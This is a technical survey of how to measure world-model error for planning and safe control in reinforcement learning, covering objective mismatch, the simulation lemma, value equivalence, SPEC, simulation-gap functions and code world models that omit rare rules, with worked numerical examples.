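Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how closely a model's likelihood tracks the reward a planner earns with it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot, then ran a planner with each. When they measured likelihood on data from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with models that had higher likelihood. On data that covered the whole range of states, they found no clear trend.

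They then looked for a model that predicts well but yields bad plans. They started from a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only the network's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. An optimiser searched for values of these parameters that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. A model can therefore have a high likelihood and still yield bad plans. The experiment does not show how often such models arise by accident, because ordinary training does not search for bad plans.

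Lambert and colleagues called the problem objective mismatch. Control engineers had met it three decades earlier and used a similar remedy. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory, which helped when data were scarce. But this weighting requires knowing a good trajectory beforehand, just as the ideal filter in closed-loop identification depends on a controller that the engineer has not designed yet.

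### The simulation lemma

The oldest distance in this field bounds how wrong a model can be about the reward a policy will earn. Suppose the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, with γ below 1. The value V of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted in this way. Let ε_R be the model's largest error in expected reward. Let ε_T be its largest error in the next-state probabilities, where the error for one state and action is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, gives a bound for every policy and every starting state:

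|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²),

where V̂ is the value that the model predicts. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replaced it with a smaller bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

Their proof tracks the overlap between the true and predicted distributions of states. The distributions are identical at the start, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. Where the distributions overlap, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the remaining probability, they differ by at most 1 per step. Summing the discounted differences gives the bound. The older proof in effect adds another ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1.

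With γ = 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100. If the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability at each step but predicts the rewards correctly, the older bound is 99 and the new one is 49.7. The new bound is exact when the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step and the model has a 1 percent chance per step of moving permanently to a state with no reward.

The lemma also limits the harm from planning on the model. Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π̂ the best policy on the model. Then

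V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive because π̂ is the best policy on the model, so the loss is at most twice the bound on the value error. In control terms, this loss is the performance degradation that Gevers and Ljung wanted to minimise in 1986.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent that simulates several candidates over H steps and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. If each simulated step misplaces at most ε_sim of the probability and the final evaluation is wrong by at most ε_eval, the error in a candidate's value is at most Hε_sim + ε_eval. The agent is sure to pick the best candidate if its value exceeds every other candidate's by more than twice this bound. A model that predicts the final value without simulating the steps has no factor of H in its error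 bound, though its prediction error may be large.

The lemma can be useless for a model of continuous motion. If a robot will certainly be at 1.00 metres and the model predicts 1.01, the two distributions do not overlap. ε_T is then 2, its maximum, and the bound permits almost any error in the value.

### Counting only the errors that change value

In 2017, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski proposed value-aware model learning, which ignores errors that make no difference to the predicted value. Choose a class 𝒱 of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state. With P the true transition probabilities and P̂ the model's, the loss is

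Σ μ(s,a) × max over V in 𝒱 of | Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a)) V(s′) |².

The outer sum runs over states s and actions a, weighted by their frequency μ in the data, and the inner sum runs over next states s′. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such a loss does not penalise a model for details that are irrelevant to every function in the class.

An example with three states shows how this can reverse a ranking. A delivery robot can be in the left lane of a path, in the right lane or in a ditch. It starts in the left lane and makes one move. It then earns 1 if it is in either lane and nothing if it is in the ditch. A slow move always keeps it in its lane but costs 0.03, so it is worth 0.97. A fast move is free but risky. Two models both predict the slow move correctly and differ on the fast one:

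| | Left | Right | Ditch | Total probability error | Value of fast move | Move chosen | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | – | 0.90 | slow | 0.97 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | slow | 0.97 |
| Model B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.98 | fast | 0.90 |

Model B is much more accurate than Model A and assigns higher probability to the recorded outcomes. But it underestimates the risk of the ditch, so its value error is 0.08 and it leads to the wrong move. Model A badly confuses the lanes, but they are worth the same, so its value error is zero.

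The result depends on the class 𝒱. If 𝒱 contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the largest value error is half the total probability error, or 0.35 for Model A and 0.08 for Model B, so Model B again has the lower loss. For Model A to have the lower loss, the functions in 𝒱 must give the two lanes equal value.

Ideally, the class would contain only the value function that the planner will use, but that function is unknown while the model is being learned. Farahmand's 2018 version therefore uses the current estimate. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes alternating between fitting the model to the latest value function and updating the value function on the new model. For much the same reason, control engineers in the 1990s alternated between fitting models and designing controllers.

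*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) linked the value-aware loss to a distance that does not depend on a particular task. Let 𝒱 contain every function whose value changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. The largest value error is then K times the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. For the robot at 1.00 metres with a prediction of 1.01, the distance is 0.01 and the value error is at most 0.01K. For smooth tasks, this bound is much tighter than the one from the simulation lemma. But at the edge of a ditch the value drops abruptly, so K must be very large and the bound becomes weak again.

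### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the designer choose the policies as well as the value functions. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, the calculation that planners repeat to find a policy's value:

T_π v(s) = expected value of r + γv(s′),

where the policy π picks the action in state s, r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set Π of policies and a set 𝒱 of functions if this calculation gives the same result on both for every π in Π and v in 𝒱. The corresponding distance adds up the differences:

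Σ over π in Π and v in 𝒱 of ‖T_π v − T̂_π v‖,

where T̂ uses the model's predictions. Model A is value equivalent to the truth for the robot's payoffs. If those two models were the only ones available, maximum likelihood would choose Model B. Grimm and colleagues prove the general point, that maximum likelihood can miss an equivalent model that was among the options.

Grimm and colleagues tested value equivalence on three tasks: navigating a maze of four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited each model's capacity so that it could not represent everything, and trained it on data from random actions, using either maximum likelihood or value equivalence. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, and in the comparisons that used true value functions, their advantage was greatest for the smallest models. They conjecture that value equivalence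 explains the success of MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model in Go, chess and Atari games.

### Comparison with the ν-gap

| Distance | Policies covered | Worst case or average | Available before a policy exists | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν-gap | Controllers whose margin exceeds it | Worst case | Yes | Stability and a bound on lost margin |
| Simulation lemma | All | Worst case | Yes | Bound on lost reward |
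| Value-aware loss | Those with value functions in the class | Worst case over the class, average over the data | Yes with a fixed class, no with the current estimate | At zero loss, planning updates are exact; bounds on sampling error |
| Value equivalence | The chosen set | Sum over the chosen sets | Yes, if the designer can name the sets | At zero loss, planning is exact if the sets cover all it needs |

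The simulation lemma most resembles the ν-gap, but it is tight in a weaker sense. Within its useful range, the ν-gap is as small as its guarantee allows for every pair of plants. The lemma's bound is exact for one specially built pair but can be very loose for others. For Model A, the lemma uses the probability error to bound the value error at 0.35, but the actual value error is zero.

Value-aware losses measure a model's errors by their effect on value, but they average over the states in the data. A planner can leave those states, and it tends to do so where the model overestimates the return. The curvature-weighted parameter error used in linear control also weights errors by their effect on cost, but only near the true plant.

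A bound on reward is also a weaker guarantee than stability. With γ = 0.99, a failure that begins after 700 steps reduces the discounted reward by at most 0.09 out of a possible 100, so a policy can lose almost none of it and still fail eventually.

### Moving the error while keeping its size

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) directly tests whether the location of an error matters more than its size. In its grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task (the positions of the agent and key, whether the agent carries the key and whether the door is open), and the other six are distractions such as a blinking light.

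Their distance, Decision-Relevant Prediction Error (DRPE), averages the weighted squared error over H = 10 predicted steps:

DRPE = average of (1/H) Σ_t Σ_j w_j (ŝ_tj − s_tj)²,

where s_tj is the j-th number at step t and ŝ_tj is its prediction. The weight w_j is zero for a distraction. For the other numbers it is either equal or proportional to how much a change in that number alters the best achievable value. With equal weights on all twelve numbers, the same formula gives the total error.

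Wang and colleagues built 48 models by adding noise to the true rules, with separate noise levels for the relevant numbers and the distractions. They also trained seven neural networks as models. The same planner used all 55 models. For the 48 noisy models, it searched every sequence of four moves.

| Noise | Total error | DRPE | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| On distractions only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
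| Mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.234 | 37% |

Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with DRPE, where −1 would mean that success always falls as the error rises. Among 77 pairs of models with total errors within 10 percent of each other, the difference in DRPE correlated at 0.97 with the difference in success.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. The planner never uses the distractions, so noise in them could not have hurt its performance. The 48 noisy models have only eight levels of relevant noise, and DRPE depends only on that level, so its correlation of −0.98 within this group mainly shows that success falls as relevant noise rises. The squared error in predicted value also had a correlation of −0.98, but it requires the exact value function, while DRPE needs only a list of the relevant numbers.

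That list has to be right, because adding a single irrelevant number to it weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weights from data, about 40 percent of the weight went to distractions and DRPE did no better than total error.

Among the seven neural networks, neither distance ranked the models reliably. The network with the lowest DRPE, 0.011, had learned only the relevant numbers, and the planner succeeded with it in 4 percent of episodes. Another network was trained on random moves, which rarely included the agent picking up the key. It predicted 0.19 for "carrying the key" after a pickup, below the 0.5 needed to open the door, so the planner never reached the goal. The network's average error on every number was still small, because the failed pickup was averaged with thousands of ordinary moves. A worst-case distance would have shown the failure.

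### Errors shared by all actions

Many recent world models compress each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the latent state that an action sequence will lead to. The planner picks the sequence whose predicted end state is closest to the goal image's latent state. Prediction error can be especially misleading here, because a model can reduce it by giving every image nearly the same latent state. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the training term that prevents this reduced prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 and made planning worse on all four tasks tested.

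They then studied healthy models and split the error in two. Start from one situation and try K candidate action sequences. Let z_j be the true end state of candidate j, p_j its prediction, and z̄ and p̄ the averages over all candidates. Then

(1/K) Σ ‖p_j − z_j‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(p_j − p̄) − (z_j − z̄)‖².

The first term on the right is the error that all candidates share, and the second is the error in the differences between them. Suppose two candidates truly end at 1 and 3, and the goal is 4. A model that predicts −2 and 0 has a squared error of 9, all of it shared, and the planner still correctly picks the second candidate. A model that predicts 2.1 and 1.9 has an error of 1.21, all of it in the differences, and the planner picks the wrong candidate. Shared error can also lead the planner to the wrong choice. Predictions of 4 and 6 have a shared error of 9 too, but the planner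 picks the first candidate because its predicted endpoint is exactly at the goal.

Min and colleagues measured both parts of the error for four kinds of model on four simulated tasks, with 256 starting situations per task and 300 candidates per situation. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of the 14, correcting the differences produced a better ranking of the candidates and better top choices than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. No combination clearly favoured correcting the shared part, but doing so was better on two tasks in a separate study of a fifth model, where the selected actions were executed.

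Even a perfect predictor would not have fixed the planner's choices on a task that involves moving a cube, because the fault lies in the latent distance itself. The distance between the true latent end state and the goal was almost unrelated to how far the cube was from its target.

Min and colleagues next tried to train models to predict differences better. They compared six training objectives on the four tasks with three random seeds each (72 runs), then tested models from three of the objectives in planning on 1,024 paired episodes. Some objectives improved the predicted differences, but the study found no clear gain in planning. On a robot-arm task, one objective reduced the error in predicted differences by 8.4 percent, while success changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5), so either a modest benefit or a loss is still possible.

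### Grading models by the decisions they support

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, propose judging a world model by the use its developers claim for it. They sort existing tests into eight levels:

| Level | What the test examines |
|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the output looks realistic |
| 1 | Whether it matches recorded futures |
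| 2 | Whether it fits the instruction and the scene |
| 3 | Whether it obeys physics |
| 4 | Whether a different action has the right effect |
| 5 | Whether predicted rewards and outcomes are right |
| 6 | Whether the model ranks policies correctly |
| 7 | Whether planning or training on the model improves decisions |

One survey covers about 40 papers on world models for training policies, evaluating them or producing data. Many of these papers report only how well the model matches recorded video and whether a policy finally succeeds, and about a dozen test whether the model ranks policies correctly. The survey argues that a developer who claims a model can improve policies should report levels 4 to 7, and that a high score for realism should never make up for a failure at any of those levels.

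They found essentially no paper that reports the exploitability gap,

V̂(π̂) − V(π̂),

which is the value that the model predicts for the policy optimised on it, minus the value that the policy actually achieves. This is the difference between designed and achieved performance, familiar from control. It is also the last of the three brackets in the simulation-lemma argument. For Model B it is 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08, slightly more than the 0.07 that the robot loses by choosing the fast move.

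A model with an exploitability gap of zero can still lead to a poor choice. Suppose the reward in the left lane is now only 0.7, so the fast move is worth 0.765 and the slow one 0.67. Model A predicts 0.66 for the fast move and, correctly, 0.67 for the slow one, so the robot picks the slow move. The gap is zero, but the robot loses 0.095 because the model undervalues the better move. Yu and colleagues also propose measuring regret, the shortfall from the best policy. Regret would reveal this loss, but measuring it requires a strong reference policy. Both measures require running the optimised policy in the real environment or a trusted simulator, so neither can be used to screen a model before a policy exists.

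### When the task changes

The change in the left lane's payoff also reversed the ranking of the two models. Model A's value error rose from 0 to 0.105, while Model B's fell from 0.08 to 0.068, and Model B now led to the correct move. A developer who chose Model A for the first task would have the wrong model for the second, even though the robot and the path had not changed.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in their grid world. They took two models, each with noise on a different distraction, and planning succeeded 97 percent of the time with both. In a second task, one of those distractions, a colour, showed which of two goals was safe. Success fell to 82 percent with the model that had noise on the colour but stayed at 97 percent with the other, even though the other model's total error was slightly higher. DRPE identified the worse model only after Wang and colleagues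 changed the weights to suit the new task.

Yu and colleagues accept the objection and argue that no single score can serve every use. They ask developers to declare the tasks, policies, actions and time horizon the model works for, and to test it on those. This seems reasonable for a factory robot with one job, but a household robot that receives new instructions every day would need a very broad declaration, and testing it could be expensive.

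Grimm and colleagues reply by including more tasks in the distance. Each added policy or value function can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and with enough of them only the true model remains. In the robot example, two tasks are enough. For each state and action, a model has three probabilities that must add up to 1, so two of them are free. Matching the value functions of both tasks fixes those two, so Model A no longer qualifies. However, a distance that covers every task requires a perfect model, and value equivalence was meant to avoid that requirement. A smaller set of tasks can still be useful, because a model that matches a few value functions for given policies also matches every weighted sum of them.

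The Wasserstein distance is another compromise, since it covers all tasks whose values change gradually. Wang and colleagues suggest publishing the error for each state variable separately so that users can apply their own weights. This works only when users understand what the variables mean, which is usually not the case for the numbers in a latent state.

The ν-gap's rankings can also change with its weights, but once the engineer fixes the weights, the ν-gap does not depend on the reward. If a new objective requires a different controller, the old guarantee still covers that controller as long as its margin on the model is large enough.

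## Distances for world models under safety constraints, 2019 to 2026

A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, by the formula v²/(2a). Suppose a planner uses a world model to decide when to brake for an obstacle, and aims to stop 5 metres short of it. Those 5 metres are the plan's constraint slack, meaning how far inside the safety limit it stays according to the model. What happens on the road depends on the model's deceleration:

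| Deceleration in the model | Predicted stopping distance | Braking starts | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 m/s² | 41.7 m | 46.7 m before the obstacle | stops 6.7 m short |
| 5 m/s² | 40 m | 45 m before the obstacle | stops 5 m short |
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 38.3 m before the obstacle | overshoots by 1.7 m |

The model with a deceleration of 4.8 m/s² makes the car brake too early, which is safe even if the model predicts fuel consumption or the feel of the steering badly. The model with 6 m/s² underestimates the stopping distance by 6.7 metres, which is more than the slack, so the car hits the obstacle. Bounds on the value error, such as the simulation lemma, treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although only errors that make a dangerous plan look safe matter for a safety limit.

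Such errors can be very hard to see in the data because cars seldom brake hard. Suppose hard braking takes up one second in 10,000. A model that is exact in ordinary driving but wrong by 1 m/s² in hard braking has a mean squared error of 0.0001. Another model, exact in hard braking but wrong by 0.1 m/s² the rest of the time, has a mean squared error of 0.01, which is a hundred times as large even though the model is much safer.

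The planner increases the danger because it searches for the most rewarding plan among those the model predicts to be safe, and risky plans are often faster. If the model has a 1 percent chance of misclassifying each dangerous plan as safe, independently of the others, a planner that compares 100 dangerous plans has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that is misclassified.

### From trajectory distance to SPEC

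Ghosh, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers*, studied reach-avoid tasks, in which a system must reach a target set of states and keep out of an unsafe set. A drone that has to fly to a landing pad without touching a wall is an example. A common way to allow for model error in such tasks is the standard simulation metric. Let ξ_S(t) be the system's state at time t and ξ_M(t) the model's, with the same controller and the same starting state. The metric is the largest distance between them over all scenarios, controllers and times:

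d_a = max ‖ξ_S(t) − ξ_M(t)‖.

The engineer enlarges the unsafe set by d_a in every direction, shrinks the target set by the same amount, and designs a controller that solves this stricter task on the model. Since the system stays within d_a of the model, the same controller solves the original task on the system.

For the car braking from 20 m/s, the metric is 1.7 metres with the 4.8 m/s² model and 6.7 metres with the 6 m/s² model. Adding the 1.7 metres as clearance is wasteful, because the 4.8 m/s² model is already too cautious.

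Ghosh and colleagues proposed a specification-centric metric, SPEC, that ignores harmless differences between the model and the system by considering only controllers that succeed on the model and fail on the system. For each of these controllers, it measures the smallest distance by which the model's trajectory avoids failure at any time. SPEC is the largest of these distances, or zero if there are no such controllers.

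Tightening the task by SPEC rules out all of these controllers, while tightening it by any less would let some through. Ghosh and colleagues proved that SPEC is therefore the smallest single number that makes the method safe in all scenarios, provided that a stricter task always leaves fewer acceptable controllers. In much the same sense, the ν-gap is the smallest distance that provides its own guarantee. For the car, SPEC is zero with the cautious model. With the 6 m/s² model it is 6.7 metres, because a plan that starts braking just under 40 metres from the obstacle stops almost 6.7 metres short of it in the model but still hits it on the road.

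A small linear example shows how far apart the two metrics can be. The system is

x1(t+1) = 2x1(t) + u(t), x2(t+1) = 0.1x2(t),

and the model wrongly adds 0.1u(t) to x2. The controller must bring the state from the origin to within 0.5 of a point on the x1 axis after 20 steps. The standard metric is 0.43, so the controller must come within 0.07 of the point on the model. SPEC is zero. The model and the system have the same x1, and the system's x2 stays at zero, so the system always ends at least as close to the point as the model does.

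### A quadrotor and a car

Ghosh and colleagues estimated both metrics by drawing scenarios and controllers at random, running each on the model and the system, and taking the largest value. If the number of runs N is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then with probability at least 1 − β, no more than a fraction ε of all scenario-controller pairs exceed the estimate. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this requires 2,964 runs.

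In the first case study, a simulated quadrotor had to stay between heights of 0.5 and 2.5 metres for one second. The model differed from the system only in how much thrust the rotors produced.

| Metric | Model's thrust too weak | Model's thrust too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, all controllers | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard, only controllers that are safe on the model | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| SPEC | 0 | 0.10 |

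If the model's thrust is too weak, any controller that keeps the model in the permitted band also works on the stronger system, so SPEC is zero. If the model's thrust is too strong, SPEC narrows the band from 2 metres to 1.8, while the standard metric over safe controllers narrows it to about 1 metre.

The first two rows of the table also show that random sampling can underestimate the maximum. The first row covers all controllers and the second only some of them, so the true value in the first row must be at least the 0.50 in the second. Random sampling found only 0.30 because controllers that drive the model and system far apart are rare among all possible controllers.

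In the second case study, a car driving behind another car in the Webots driving simulator had to stay within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre for about six seconds. The model was a simple set of equations for the car's position, speed and heading. The controller succeeded on the system in 2,519 of the 2,964 scenarios. SPEC came to 0.34 metres, so a controller must keep the model within 0.16 metres of the centre. This is a severe restriction, since the car could start up to 0.2 metres off centre.

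The camera software caused the failures, not the car's dynamics. In one case the car started at an angle and the other vehicle hid the right edge of the lane, so the software picked the wrong lines and miscalculated the centre. SPEC reflected this error because it compares the whole system's behaviour, including its sensors. Ghosh and colleagues traced the cause from the failed runs.

The standard metric, if computed over all possible inputs, can be reused for new tasks, whereas SPEC must be recomputed. SPEC is also awkward to measure on real hardware, because only runs in which the system fails contribute to it. This is less of a problem in a simulator, where 445 lane departures do no harm.

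### Error bounds that depend on the state

Both metrics give one number for whole trajectories, so a model that is poor in one place makes the controller cautious everywhere. A simulation-gap function instead bounds the error of a single step, separately for each state x and input u:

|f̂(x,u) − f(x,u)| ≤ γ(x,u).

Here f is the engineer's model, and f̂ is a detailed simulator that stands in for reality. The controller must be safe for every next state between f − γ and f + γ. For a car, γ could be small in gentle driving and large in hard braking, so the controller would leave a larger safety margin only in hard braking.

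*Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) built each such function as a weighted sum of formulas that the engineer chooses in advance. For a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, accounting for the gap shrank the set of states in which the controller could keep the robot safe. The original model had wrongly indicated that the controller could also do this in the excluded states.

A poor choice of formulas can make the bound too large, so Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, used a neural network instead. They compared the model and simulator at a grid of states and inputs and trained the network so that its output stayed above the observed errors. To extend the bound between grid points, they assumed the error changes at a limited rate and added a correction based on that rate, how fast the network's output can change,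 and the grid spacing.

This correction can be larger than the measured error. In one example, a robot on a floor 3 metres square moves at most 0.3 metres along each axis per time step. The network's bound on the error along one axis is at most 0.11 metres at the grid points. The correction adds about 0.20 metres, so the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.31 metres, more than the robot can move along that axis in one step. Most of the correction comes from the network. A constant bound would need only the part that comes from the error itself, which would lower the guaranteed limit to about 0.13 metres. Collecting the data and training took about a day and a half, though this model has only two states and two inputs.

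*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) extended the idea to simulators with random behaviour, for which the guarantee holds with high confidence. All these guarantees cover only the simulator, so the engineer still needs a bound on the error between the simulator and the real robot.

### A counterpart of the ν-gap test

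The ν-gap test compares a distance between two plants with the stability margin of a controller on one of them. A similar test for a world model would compare the model's error with a policy's slack. Let J(π) be the constraint cost of policy π on the real system, such as the expected number of collisions, and Ĵ(π) the cost that the model predicts. If the limit is ℓ, the policy's slack is ℓ − Ĵ(π). For a class Π of policies, define

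m = max over π in Π of [J(π) − Ĵ(π)].

Any policy in the class with slack of at least m is then safe on the real system, because

J(π) ≤ Ĵ(π) + m ≤ ℓ.

This class-wide test is a simple construction rather than a published theorem, though several published results contain the same inequality for a single policy. No number smaller than m would work for every limit ℓ. For one fixed limit, it may be enough to use the largest slack among policies in the class that exceed the limit in reality. That number is SPEC, expressed in costs instead of distances.

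| | ν-gap test | Slack test |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | ν-gap below the stability margin | m at most the slack |
| Errors that count | in either direction | only underestimates of the cost |
| Covers | every controller with enough margin | policies in the chosen class with enough slack |
| Requires | both plants' transfer functions | true costs of all policies in the class, or a bound on the errors |
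| Guarantees | stability | the cost limit |

Because m measures errors in only one direction, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. It changes if the model and system are swapped, and it is negative if the model overestimates the cost of every policy. It still satisfies a triangle inequality, so m between a simple model and reality is at most m between the model and a simulator plus m between the simulator and reality.

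The value of m also depends heavily on the class of policies. The car model with 6 m/s² underestimates the stopping distance from speed v by v²/60, which is 1.7 metres at 10 m/s, 6.7 metres at 20 m/s and 15 metres at 30 m/s. A slack of 5 metres is therefore enough for all policies that stay below 17.3 m/s, but not for a class that includes faster driving. The ν-gap does not depend on which controllers the engineer considers, but the local gap for nonlinear systems depends similarly on the size of the signals.

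Estimating m directly would require running every policy in the class on the real system, including the dangerous ones. Published theorems avoid this by bounding a policy's cost error in terms of the model's one-step errors. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give a bound that follows from the simulation lemma. If costs are between 0 and c_max per step, the discount factor is γ, and simulator and reality start from the same states, the bound is

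c_max γ ε_T / (1−γ)²,

where ε_T is the share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. A policy's true slack is at least its slack in simulation minus this bound, apart from a small term for costs beyond the recorded horizon.

If c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces only one thousandth of the probability, the bound is 9.9, while the largest possible cost is 100. If the limit is 5, no policy can have enough slack, because its simulated cost would have to be negative.

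*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and true next states instead. It bounds the cost error by the average of this distance times γL/(1−γ), where L limits how much the future cost can change per unit of distance. If L is 1 per metre and the simulator is off by a millimetre, the bound is about 0.1. But L may have to be very large near an obstacle, as at the edge of the delivery robot's ditch. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has a bound of the same form for a policy that first estimates which environment it is in. The policy's cost can exceed the limit by at most a constant times the error in that estimate, which should shrink as real data accumulate.

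### A model with one missing rule

In a code world model, a large language model writes a program that predicts the next state, and an ordinary planner uses the program to search for good actions. Developers typically accept the program if it reproduces a sample of recorded transitions. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what happens when the sample lacks a rare but important event.

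One of the test systems is a cart that starts near zero on a line. A small reward lies far to the left and a large one far to the right, behind a wall that stops the cart on contact. The model is the same program without the wall, so its predictions match the true ones to within the test's tolerance of 10⁻⁹ as long as the cart does not touch the wall.

A planner with the true rules goes left and earns 17.77 per episode. With the model, the planner drives right and hits the wall. It replans at every step, but the model still predicts that it can drive through the wall, so it stays there until the episode ends. This happened in all 20 episodes at every wall position tested.

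| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 random runs all miss it | Return with the wall-less model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

These returns measure lost reward, not whether the cart broke a safety limit. If the wall were a cliff edge, the same planner would drive the cart over it in every episode.

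Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs. On the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop, every sample without a contact led to a program that passed the test but lacked the rule and misled the planner. When the sample included contacts, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In a two-dimensional world, where the cart's counterpart stops at the edge of a round or square patch, none of 156 attempts recovered the patch, even though the sample included contacts with it. So a recorded example of a rare event is sometimes not enough for the model to learn the rule.

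### What samples can establish

If an event occurs in a fraction r of random runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1−r)^N. When they all miss it, any distance estimated from those runs is the same as if the event did not exist. For the cart whose model omits the wall, the estimate would then be zero, even though the true loss is nearly all of the attainable return.

The sampling guarantee for SPEC can hold even when the estimate misses a rare failure. Suppose a car fails in one scenario out of 10,000 and the model never does. The 2,964 runs that Ghosh and colleagues used would miss that scenario 74 percent of the time, and the estimate of SPEC would then be zero. The guarantee would still hold because it allows the distance to exceed the estimate in up to 1 percent of scenarios. Lowering that share to one in a million would take about 30 million runs.

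Adding more random runs is an inefficient remedy because a planner does not choose its actions at random, so it can consistently hit an error that random runs rarely reveal. With the wall at position 8, random runs touch the wall 1.1 percent of the time, while the misled planner touches it every time.

If the model and system both change gradually, a random test is more likely to detect a large error, because a large error at one point implies errors throughout the surrounding region. Aguilar Martín used this to calculate which errors the cart's test could rule out with high probability. The part of the state space covered this way contained only 1.9 percent of the points at which the misled planner queried its model. The argument also fails at the wall, where the cart's speed drops to zero instantly. For the same reason, a simulation-gap function that assumes a limited rate of change gives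 no guarantee near such a wall.

One could instead test the model on the states the planner considers. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a companion study of board-game-like settings, recommends either this or judging the model by actual play. But its results suggest that average accuracy on those states is not enough. One program predicted every sampled transition correctly and was over 98 percent accurate on the states the planner visited, yet the planner still lost systematically because the program lacked a decisive rule. Actual play reveals such an omission, but when the missing rule concerns safety, the first run to reveal it may cause an accident. Developers therefore need a trusted simulator or a safe way to stop the run.

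In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 using a program that captured all the rules exactly, the same as with the true environment. When a language model predicted each next state instead, the planner scored zero, while random actions scored 3.8. The comparison is not entirely even, because the language model was so slow that the planner could look only two steps ahead instead of three, and some of the model's replies were unreadable.

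### Planning safely without a known distance

The true error is hard to measure, so practical methods use a proxy. SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, uses disagreement between simulators. It randomly varies physical properties of the simulator, such as friction, and has several versions predict the next state. During training, it adds the variance of these predictions, times a constant, to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid states where the versions disagree.

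As and colleagues tested the penalty on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, training the policies only in simulation. Policies trained with random variation but no penalty met the safety limit in simulation and broke it by a wide margin in reality. With the penalty, the policies met the limit on both machines. The researchers prove that a large enough penalty guarantees safety, but whether the variance among the simulated versions is large enough depends on how close those versions are to reality. If a real wall is missing from every version, the versions do not differ there and the penalty is zero.

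*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes SPOWL, an agent that compares plans with a cautious policy instead of a fixed limit. SPOWL learns a value-equivalent world model, which predicts rewards and costs without reconstructing what the agent observes. It also trains a policy to keep costs near zero. At each step, it uses the model to simulate both the policy's actions and other candidate plans three steps ahead, with learned estimates for what comes later. It prefers plans predicted to earn at least the policy's average reward and incur no more than its average cost. Before acting, it compares the plan's first action with the policy's action, and uses the policy's unless the plan's is predicted to be at least as good on both reward and cost.

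This comparison removes any error that affects the plan and the policy equally. If the model underestimates all costs by 2, a fixed limit admits plans that are too dangerous, but the ranking of plan and policy does not change. The comparison does not remove an error that affects only the plan, such as a wall on its route that the model omits.

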